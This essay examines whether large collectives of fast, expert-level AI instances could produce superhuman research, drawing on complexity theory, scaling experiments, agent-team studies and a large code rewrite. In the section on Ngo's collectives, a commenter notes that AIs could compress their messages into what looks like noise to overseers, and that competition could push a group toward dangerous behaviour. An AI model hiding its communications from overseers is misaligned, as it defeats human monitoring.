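The example system could accumulate results quickly in fields that need no experiments. An instance takes two weeks to do a four-year research project, about the length of a doctorate, so it could finish 25 in a row in a year. Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that AI systems' culture would eventually develop much faster than ours, because people have to compress what they know into words and reconstruct it from someone else's words.

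They are less sure about specialisation. Agents in today's AI groups often differ only in the instructions they receive, and the gains often come from working in parallel. Errors accumulate along with results, as they do over the steps of a long task.

### What mathematicians have proved

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers given sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, but no program can solve them for every input in about *n*² steps.

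The proof constructs such a problem from a program that reads the text of any other program, runs it on that text for up to *n*² steps and then gives the opposite answer. No program limited to *n*² steps can always match these answers, because when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. Running the other program and reversing its answer takes somewhat more than *n*² steps, but *n*³ is enough.

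This shows that extra steps can bring new abilities, but not that the example system has any. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while the system has a fixed ten-million-fold advantage over one expert. No fixed factor turns *n*² steps into *n*³ for every *n*. In practice, a factor of ten million makes up the difference for any input up to ten million symbols long, if the work divides perfectly. But the contrary program is also an artificial problem with no practical use.

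The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's "logical depth" as roughly the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs nearly as short as the shortest one. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A list of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program is essentially a copy of the list. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. One example might be the final state of a long, complicated simulation.

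Bennett proved that no fast process is likely to make a deep object out of shallow ones. If the example system produced a deep result, people starting from scratch would have no quick way to reach it, though they could copy it once they had it. No general method can calculate an object's depth, so nobody can rule out a shortcut to a particular discovery, such as a new drug.

Neither result distinguishes between one fast computer and many slow ones. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that spreading some calculations across many machines barely speeds them up. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used one of these calculations in 1996 to design "time-lock puzzles", which keep a message secret for a chosen length of time. The solver takes a number, squares it, divides by a fixed number *N*, keeps the remainder and repeats. If the starting number is 3 and *N* is 77, the results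 are 9, 4, 16 and 25. In a real puzzle, *N* has hundreds of digits and the solver must repeat the step billions or trillions of times. Each squaring uses the previous remainder, so 100,000 computers working side by side are little better than one, while a single computer 100 times as fast finishes in a hundredth of the time.

Whoever sets the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to make *N*, and can use them to skip nearly all the squaring. A solver with many computers might do better by searching for those primes, because that work, unlike the squaring, can be split among them. Even without a shortcut, predictions of how long a puzzle will last can be badly wrong. Rivest set one in 1999 that he expected to take about 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

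### The dog mind

Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would ever reach a human insight, which is an objection to the idea that more of the same thinking can produce something new. He is probably right about dogs. For a dog trying to prove a theorem, *q* is zero, so a million attempts would all fail. Picking the best of 100,000 dog thoughts would still give only a thought that a dog could have, and dogs write nothing down for other dogs to build on. Vinge allowed that the outcome might differ if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but then the rewiring would be the important change.

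But humans, unlike dogs, have a record of forming new concepts. People with brains like ours began without numbers, writing or any idea of a germ, and eventually produced all three. So there is some chance that human minds will form a new concept, given enough people and time.

The concepts did take a very long time, and some of the most important came from people far more capable than a good expert. A hundred thousand competent physicists might not achieve what Newton did. But Leibniz also invented calculus, and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, which suggests that earlier work had already laid much of the groundwork. This is only partly encouraging for the example system, since Leibniz and Wallace were exceptional too.

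There may also be insights as far beyond human minds as theorems are beyond dogs. Some people doubt this, arguing that a mind with a fully general language can express any thought. That is hard to establish, because people wouldn't notice that they lacked a concept no human could form. Someone whose numerals could express every whole number might think them complete and never notice that fractions were missing. If such insights exist, the example system will never have them, but it could still surprise people with any of the enormous number of ideas that humans could have but haven't yet had.

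### The abstraction barrier

A more recent version of the objection, specific to AI, is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis put forward by Alexander Lerchner and discussed in a paper he wrote with Genewein and others. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, which already contains human concepts. According to the hypothesis, they may be very good at recombining those concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover a new basic concept, because something that experiences the world must first connect physical reality to symbols.

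They illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but limited to what scientists knew before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, starting with no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has a similar worry for a different reason. He argues, as Genewein and colleagues report, that people have to form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. Machines that exchange data at high speed may not need such models and may never learn to form them.

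In the coverage formula, the barrier would make *q* zero for every problem that needs a new concept and leave it positive for every problem that needs only a new combination of existing concepts. A system could then solve many open problems without ever starting a new science.

The thought experiment about Newton is a weaker objection than it looks. No single person of 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. It took many generations, each using the concepts and instruments of the one before. So a fair test would let the model's copies build on one another's work and run experiments. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that our present understanding took a society-wide effort over millennia.

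Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) and produced a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. These results show that AI can go beyond what people have already written down. But people supplied the problems and the basic concepts, so the results do not settle whether more thinking can become a new ability.

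The barrier is mainly a reason to doubt that current methods could build the example system. By definition, its instances are as able as good experts, who sometimes form new concepts. If real systems cannot form new concepts, accumulation will eventually slow as they run out of useful combinations of existing ones. Even without the barrier, forming new scientific concepts would still require waiting for experiments.

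### Searches that grow too fast

For many problems, *q* is so small that it might as well be zero. Suppose a solution consists of 12 steps, with ten options at each and only one right choice. There are a trillion possible routes, so 100,000 random attempts have about one chance in ten million of finding the right one. This is why, as Genewein and colleagues point out, simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every problem outside toy examples. Strong chess programs do search, but they are strong largely because they are good at selecting which moves to examine.

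An expert can also use judgement to narrow the ten options at each step to two. If she never discards the right one, only 4,096 routes remain, and 100,000 random attempts are almost certain to find the solution. But a 40-step problem would still leave her about a trillion routes. So which problems the example system can solve depends far more on how well each instance can judge whether a step is promising than on whether there are 100,000 instances or a million. It also helps if people or programs can check each step as they go, because 40 steps with two options each then require at most 80 checks.

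Sotala attributes a related argument about prediction to Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence. They argue that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point, because the world is so unpredictable that a planner has to consider exponentially more possibilities to see slightly further ahead. Weather forecasts, for example, are less accurate for later days because small measurement errors grow. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that there is no evidence people are close to them.

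These limits can also be less restrictive than they seem. Many theorems about hard problems concern exact solutions or the worst possible cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Genewein and colleagues observe that even a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, because it cannot search the whole game. Yet programs that play far from perfectly can still play extremely well.

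It is hard to know beforehand how good an approximation can be. Genewein and colleagues compare this with compressing a file. Any program shorter than the shortest one that reproduces the file exactly can only reproduce it with some loss. The loss varies from file to file, and the only general way to find out how large it is is to run the programs. The same may be true of many practical problems, in which case people cannot tell from theory how well the example system would do at them and will learn only when it produces an answer.

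### Many minds or one

The objections so far mostly concern what a single kind of mind can think. Genewein and colleagues argue that a large enough group of such minds could be superintelligent anyway. They concede that giving any one of today's models more computing power to reason for longer is not enough, because its results soon level off. But if computing power kept growing while AI systems never got past the human level, operators could run millions or even billions of instances, each orders of magnitude faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI, even though no individual instance would be a genius. They suggest that the main question may be whether computing power can keep growing for long enough.

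Genewein and colleagues present their argument as plausible and don't claim to have proved it. Its best support comes from human organisations, since a research institute can solve problems that no polymath could. But institutes also benefit from the differences between their members, and copies of one model start out identical. They leave open how to organise a group of copies, and whether it would be superhuman at most research or only at a fairly narrow set of tasks. The example system, with 100,000 instances at 100 times human speed, is also much smaller than the one they have in mind.

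*AGIs as collectives* is more cautious about the benefit of adding minds. Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a brain have developed to fit one another, whereas two people have to communicate through language. He also mentions a difficulty in training a group. A member that starts to learn a new skill may get in the others' way and make the group's results worse. The training then discourages that member from continuing, so the group could miss an ability that any of its members might have learned alone.

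Ngo defines a collective AGI as many individually intelligent AIs that work together much as people do. He expects people to end up with collectives, since anyone who has trained one capable AI will want to copy it. He thinks a collective might be easier to understand than a single AI that does the same amount of intellectual work, because its members have to pass messages in a shared language. He also thinks it would probably be less single-minded, because its members may want different things. But he adds that competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

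In the discussion under Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many, because copies can share all, some or none of their memory, and one network may be descended from another. He suggested testing this by cutting the cables between two groups of computers and seeing whether both sides carry on pursuing goals. In the example system they would, since every instance has its own task and working memory. Hobson also pointed out that AIs with little room for messages would compress them until they looked like random noise to anyone who couldn't decode them, so a shared language might not make the group easier to follow.

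Wei Dai, the other critic, questioned what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo explained that the main arguments for expecting danger from AI depend on it having certain properties, such as strongly goal-directed behaviour, so an AI in which these properties are weaker should be less dangerous. Wei Dai replied that AI can go wrong in many separate ways, and that most types of AGI, including the less goal-directed ones, are probably unsafe. Ngo thought most of those possibilities had received too little scrutiny to deserve much confidence.

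Wei Dai and Ngo also disagreed about the value of coordination. Dai had argued elsewhere that AGI would greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo doubted that easier coordination would matter much, because he expected AIs to differ so widely in intelligence that those differences would count for more. His view challenges any argument from numbers, since a huge collection of ordinary minds may not stay ahead for long if a rival can build a much better one.

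Yet Ngo also thinks a group has one clear advantage over a single mind, the ability to reorganise itself. The rules under which people cooperate help solve problems, as when a well-run debate exposes a bad argument, and they are much easier to change than a brain. The example system could split into 1,000 teams of 100 instances, give each team a different way of working on the same problems, and adopt the best one for everyone. In a day, each team would do 10,000 hours of expert work if its instances each ran for an hour, or 240,000 hours if they never stopped. The system could therefore compare a thousand forms of organisation in less time than a company usually takes to plan a single restructuring.

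## What experiments with more computation and more agents show

Nobody has run 100,000 fast experts, but researchers have given the same AI model more attempts, more time to reason or more copies to work with, and measured the difference. Because the model stays the same, any improvement must come from how much thinking is done or how it is organised. These models are not ordinary human-level thinkers, so the results are better evidence of how performance changes with the amount of thinking than of what the example system could do.

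### Many attempts at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models make up to 10,000 separate attempts at each problem in mathematics and programming tests. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The last column of this table shows the coverage that the earlier formula for repeated attempts would predict from the single-attempt success rate if every problem were equally hard.

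| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | Almost 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | Almost 100% |

The gains are large. On software repair, a weaker model given 250 attempts beat the best single-attempt result at the time, which was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger models. Extra attempts could also save money. With the same tools, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

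But the gains are far smaller than the formula predicts, because the problems are not equally hard. A model's average success rate may come mostly from a few problems that it solves often, while it has almost no chance of solving the rest. A forecast for 10,000 attempts based only on the average would have been much too high.

Some models gained nothing from more attempts. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family on competitive programming, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that these models had seen too little programming text in training. The failures don't prove that the models' chance of success is zero, because by the rule of thumb given earlier, a model that fails 10,000 times could still have a chance of 3 in 10,000 per attempt.

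A problem also counts towards coverage when nobody can tell which of the answers is right. Programmers can run tests on a piece of code, but the mathematics problems had no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried automatic ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most common one or having a second model score them all. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems that the best picking method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced many more correct answers, but these were too rare to be the most common answer to a problem, and the scoring model did not pick them out.

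A better checker might have done so. When Brown and colleagues read a sample of correct answers to easier problems, the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, so a careful reader could have used it to help judge the answers. Automatic tests are imperfect too. About 11% of the software problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and for 35 of 122 programming problems the tests rejected solutions known to be correct.

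### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The problems in *Large Language Monkeys* all had known answers, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an experiment on 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from his catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. He picked problems whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. Five AI models made one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

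OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | No successes |

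More computation solved more problems, but the cost per solution rose. The two solutions in the official run cost roughly $10,000 each, including failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost more than $65,000 each, although some of that money was spent solving the first two problems again.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also in effect tested a larger budget by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The attempts they stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Nearly doubling the budget raised the number of problems Astra solved from two to three. The third, number 1, cost $405, and they removed it from the official score.

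Problem 1, which Erdős had worked on in 1931, was the oldest of the five. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two selections of numbers have the same total. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Astra disproved this by using matrices to construct sets whose largest number is an ever smaller fraction of 2*ⁿ*.

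We can't tell from the 172 failures what a much larger budget would achieve. If each of the 56 problems had a 1% chance of being solved per attempt, 172 failures in a row would still happen about 18% of the time. Making 1,000 attempts at each problem would then solve nearly all of them and cost about $17 million, at $300 an attempt. If the chance is zero, the same spending would solve none. Astra could probably solve some of the problems with enough attempts and not others, but nobody yet knows how many.

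The attempts varied more than one might expect from copies of a single model. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six answers to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two answers to problem 1 were essentially the same.

The quality of the model mattered at least as much as the budget, since four other advanced models solved nothing with the same $300 allowance. Some of the failures may also have come from the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean. In an earlier case, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep known result from scratch.

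Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of mathematics manuscripts. That is a striking change in two months, but it was not a controlled comparison, so nobody can tell how much came from extra computation and how much from a better model. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such announcements, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements often also omit the cost and the number of attempts, and without them readers cannot tell whether a model solves one problem in ten or one in ten thousand.

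### Longer reasoning and better memory

A model can also think longer about a single attempt. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and scores more for finishing in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests Astra at six levels of reasoning effort and under two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model and controls what it can see of its earlier work. The standard harness lets Astra keep only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve Astra's private reasoning from move to move and condense the record when it grows too long.

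| Reasoning effort | Score with the standard harness | Score with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more reasoning generally raises Astra's score, but with diminishing returns. Going from low to medium effort adds 21 points, while going from extra high to maximum adds only 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical of reasoning models. One exception to the trend is that Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The run at maximum effort was also the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000 against nearly $50,000 with no reasoning, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves when it reasoned before each one.

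Memory made a much bigger difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning and good memory beat Astra with maximum reasoning and the standard harness by 34 points. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, better memory also let it use about half as many tokens and finish 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI had found the same effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and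 it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

This is how a single instance accumulates work, and it can build on what it did earlier only if it remembers it. This also means that a forecaster can badly underestimate a model by testing it with the wrong software. In practice people overestimated the improvement, because they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still much better than Sol but a smaller gain than the headlines suggested.

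*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues more generally that once a model is capable enough, its performance on long tasks depends increasingly on the system around it. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this, but other tests don't. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models persistent memory, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. On an earlier set of open conjectures, neither the library nor the more elaborate agent had led to more solutions than a basic agent with minimal tools. Organisation probably helps most when the simpler arrangement wastes something important, as the standard harness wasted Sol's reasoning.

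### More agents

An agent is an instance that can use tools and respond to what happens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, members worked alone and pooled their results at the end. In the second they reported to a coordinator, in the third they talked directly to one another, and in the fourth they did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and task, each with the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

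| Task | Effect of a team compared with a single agent | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a coordinator | The work divides into separate parts |
| Searching the web | 9.2% better when agents talk directly | Agents can look in different places |
| Planning in a game | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team | Each step depends on earlier ones |

These are relative changes, so an improvement of 80.8% would take a score of 40% to about 72%. One would expect this pattern from serial depth.

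Teams do worse partly because a single agent can see its whole history, while team members must share what they have seen through messages that leave things out. Teams also did worse on tasks that involve many tools, because each member had too little of the budget left to use them well. Adding agents usually made the result worse once a single agent was already getting more than 45% of a task right.

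Mistakes can also spread through a team. By the measure Kim and colleagues used, teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because no agent checked the work before it went into the final answer. A coordinator that checked the work reduced this to 4.4. On simpler tests, where each agent gives one answer and the team votes, adding agents generally helps because their errors tend to cancel out.

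The fixed budget is a fair way to compare forms of organisation, but it puts teams at a disadvantage. If four agents share what one agent had, each can do only a quarter as much. The example system wouldn't have this problem, because adding a second instance doesn't reduce the first one's budget. Its instances would still lose information in messages and pass on mistakes, so Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence about these problems than about the total benefit of having more instances.

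Larger teams can be less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers can delay a project, measured how many tokens agents used to build applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, as coordination took up more of the work. This result concerns efficiency, so a team of 20 might still finish sooner than a team of eight.

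In *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026), going from 100 to 500 agents raised the realism of one simulation only from 81.8% to 82.0%, while a measure of the agents' diversity fell from 43% to 33%. The paper attributes this to repeated summarising, which gradually made the agents more alike. With a method that preserved more of their differences, realism rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. The paper was promoting this method, and one simulation is limited evidence. Still, the result illustrates how a larger group of copies can contain little more variety than a small one.

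A team of agents with varied skills can still fail if work goes to the wrong agent. *MonoScale* (2026) describes two teams of ten agents that had the same mix of skills and were given the same scientific question, which they could answer only by looking at a picture in a paper. In the first team, the program that assigned the work kept sending it to an agent that searched text, and the team failed. In the second, the program had learned from earlier tasks that another agent could read images, and the team succeeded. The researchers chose this single example to show off their method, so we can't infer from it how often teams fail this way.

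Genewein and colleagues suggest that the abilities of AI groups might grow in proportion to their size, or even faster. They expect such groups to communicate so much faster than people that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, removing the need for layers of managers. They cite two 2026 studies, by Ord and by Qi and colleagues, as part of a body of work on how adding agents shortens running time but uses more tokens in total, and how the result depends on how the agents are organised and whether the task can be divided. The experiments described here offer little support for abilities growing faster than group size. But they used at most 500 agents, none as able as a good expert at everything, so they don't rule out such growth for the example system.

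### Rewriting a large program in 11 days

The clearest example of many instances completing one large project is the rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, the web's main programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 instances worked at once, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at public prices.

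Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one instance wrote the new version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another made the corrections. When he ran this on all the files, the instances began undoing one another's work within two minutes, so he forbade the commands that caused it and split the instances into four groups with separate copies of the code. At the peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

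None of the code worked at first. But Bun already had a test suite that makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on which language Bun is written in. The instances ran the tests, fixed what failed and ran them again, until everything passed on six types of computer. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

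Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, 64 instances did 6,000 hours of expert work in 11 days. They ran for up to about 16,900 instance-hours, which gives a speed ratio of about 0.36, compared with 100 for the example system. The ratio would be somewhat higher if fewer instances were running for part of the time. Each instance was slower than an engineer, but the port was quick because the work could be divided among many instances that ran around the clock. It cost about $27 per hour of expert work, not counting Sumner's own time, compared with the $50 to $100 an engineer might charge.

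The example fits the earlier account of how projects that once took too much thinking time become ordinary. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the job by hand, because they would have had to stop improving Bun for a year. An expert could have translated any of the files, so the result was new only in its scale and speed.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he had reasons to present the project favourably. At least part of his account is easy to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the version of Anthropic's coding program on his own computer, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Sumner used a pre-release model that was more capable than its predecessors. Nobody ran the same project with an older model or with only one instance, so it is impossible to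 say how much of the success came from the number of instances.

The port also had a thorough automatic test of whether the work was right, which few projects have. The Lean proofs had one too, as did, in a simpler way, the games that end when the player wins. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a warning by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that mathematics gives right-or-wrong feedback and endless opportunities for practice, while cancer research and military strategy do not. This seriously limits what the experiments support. Where nobody can check the answers easily, we should expect results from many instances to be closer to those of *Large Language Monkeys* on mathematics, where the right answer was nearly always among those generated but the methods for picking one missed it more than half the time.

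### Groups of people

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying how firms grow in order to understand how groups of agents will. A few open experiments in collective thinking are closer to the example system than firms are, because the groups grew quickly and worked on a single problem.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people did. They had a day for each move, discussed it on a forum, read suggestions from a few young experts and then voted. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Nearly all of his opponents would have lost to him quickly on their own, but together they made him work exceptionally hard.

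This took organisation as well as numbers. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old master, gathered and organised the best analysis from the forum, and the voters followed her advice for most of the game. Late in the game, they rejected one of her recommendations and chose a weaker move. Like the language models, the group was more reliable at finding good answers than at picking them out by voting.

The Polymath projects, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started in 2009, invited anyone to help prove theorems on public blogs. In the first project, a couple of dozen active contributors found a new proof of a difficult theorem in combinatorics in about six weeks. A later project built on Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The group lowered that limit to 4,680, then to 246 by combining its work with a new method that James Maynard had found alone.

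The work in the primes project was easy to divide because people could improve separate parts of Zhang's argument and see at once whether the number had gone down. Its two biggest ideas still came from individuals. Another Polymath project failed to solve one of Erdős's problems, but it simplified the problem in a way that Tao used when he solved it five years later. A group can thus contribute to a discovery without making it. Coverage and benchmark scores would not measure that contribution.

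Unlike a collection of copies, the members of these groups had different knowledge and habits, and they joined when they thought they had something to add. They were also short of time, and most left after a comment or two. The example system would have less variety and far more persistence, and no experiment so far has measured the net effect of these two differences.

### Whether anyone predicted the results

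None of these studies published a curve before measuring it. Brown and colleagues fitted a formula to their results afterwards. If *c* is coverage and *k* is the number of attempts, then

*c* ≈ exp(*a* × *kᵇ*)

where *a* and *b* are numbers that depend on the model and the test. The formula fits most of their curves well and a few of them poorly. They also noticed that models from the same family have curves of similar shape, so that a weaker model simply needs some fixed multiple of the attempts. This could be useful for forecasting, because a few attempts by a new model might be enough to place it on a curve that researchers already know.

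Extending such a curve very far is risky. If we fit the formula to the two results for software repair, 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, it predicts about 76% with 10,000 attempts and 85% with 100,000. When *b* is negative, as it is here, the formula approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, which must be wrong if the model has no chance of solving some of the problems. Even a perfect curve would predict only the share of problems solved, not which ones the model would solve or how.

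Kim and colleagues came closest to a real forecast. They built a statistical model from part of their data and used it to predict the rest. The model correctly predicted the best form of organisation, including whether to use a team, in 87% of the remaining cases. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in how well the agents did, so its predictions of their performance would often be wrong.

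Some of the people closest to the work were surprised by the results. Sumner did not expect the port to succeed when he started, but changed his mind a few days later, when most of the tests began to pass. Before launching its games, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. But Astra, with good memory and maximum reasoning, needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

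## Whether people could understand the work, given unlimited time

People who fail to predict what a system will produce might still hope to understand it afterwards. The example system has only thoughts that an expert could have had, so it seems that a patient enough person could study its work and catch up. This argument has four premises:

1. Each step of the work is within human ability.
2. People can follow any finite chain of such steps, given notes and patience.
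3. Anyone who follows every step understands the result.
4. The work stays the same while people study it.

If all four are true, people could understand the work given enough time. In practice they have little time, but this section assumes they have as much as they want.

### Steps within human ability

By definition, an expert could have taken each step of the example system's reasoning, but different steps might require different experts. A single argument might move from number theory to crystal chemistry, and someone who wanted to follow all of it would have to train in both, which they could do given unlimited time.

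It matters more whether the instances write the steps down. Experts often can't explain their own judgements, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom. Instances as good as experts would probably have such hunches too. Their notes might then give a complete argument for a result without explaining what led them to it, so a reader could check the result but not learn how to find the next one.

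### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people have a great power to construct explanations that match objective truths about nature. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain, limited only by speed and memory.

The claim draws on a comparison with computers. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, if it has enough time and storage. If human understanding is universal in the same way, people can make up for slow thinking by taking more time and for poor memory by taking notes. *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a LessWrong post, summarises Deutsch's conclusion that there is no qualitative distinction between an AI and a human being. One reader objected that a truly universal computer needs infinite memory, which no brain has. A finite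 memory limits which concepts a mind can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. People also can't wipe and reload their brains, so the structures they were born with may limit them permanently.

Critics of Deutsch also point out that a computer only has to run a program somebody gives it, whereas an explainer has to create the explanation. This difference matters less for people studying an AI's finished work, because the AI has already created the explanation.

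The objection about memory is harder to dismiss. Notebooks can store information, but they don't increase the number of things a person can think about at once. If a result depends on how 20 quantities interact, a reader can look up each of the 190 pairs and still not understand how all 20 work together. People usually get around this limit by forming a concept that combines many facts into one. "Temperature", for example, sums up the motion of an enormous number of molecules.

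The example system's instances are only as able as human experts, so people should be able to understand any idea that one instance can, which would not be true of a more capable mind. But the system could also produce results that none of its instances understands. For example, 100,000 instances could each settle one case of a problem and a program could combine the answers, without any person or instance having understood the whole argument.

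Prerequisites are a more serious obstacle. In ten calendar years, one instance completes 1,000 expert-years of dependent steps, as much as 25 people could do in consecutive 40-year careers. Learning is much quicker than discovery. A physics student absorbs the main results of more than three centuries in under a decade. But if learning took a tenth as long as discovery, a course covering the instance's work would still last 100 years, and nobody would live to finish it. If learning took a fiftieth as long, the course would last 20 years, and a determined student could finish before she was 40.

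If humanity had unlimited time, people could get through the longer course one after another, but each would know only the part they had time to learn. For any one person to understand the whole work, someone would have to keep finding shorter ways to teach it.

### Proofs too long to survey

Someone can follow every step of an argument and still not understand why its conclusion is true. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They drew up a list of well over a thousand patterns and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them. A computer then checked each pattern and confirmed that such a map could not contain it. As the computer scientist Richard Lipton explains in *the four color theorem*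 (2009), people cannot verify the proof because it relies on this checking.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof was a new kind of mathematics. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check all of it herself. He thought theirs had a gap, which they had filled with the result of a well-designed experiment. Critics replied that much traditional mathematics rests on the same sort of evidence, because mathematicians also trust long calculations. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

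With unlimited time, a person could check every pattern by hand, which would leave no gap in the proof and remove the need for an experiment. She would still know little more about why four colours are always enough to colour a map, because checking the thousandth pattern is no more enlightening than checking the tenth. Perhaps no better reason exists, in which case she understands all there is to understand. But her list of cases would be little help with a different problem, whereas a general reason might help.

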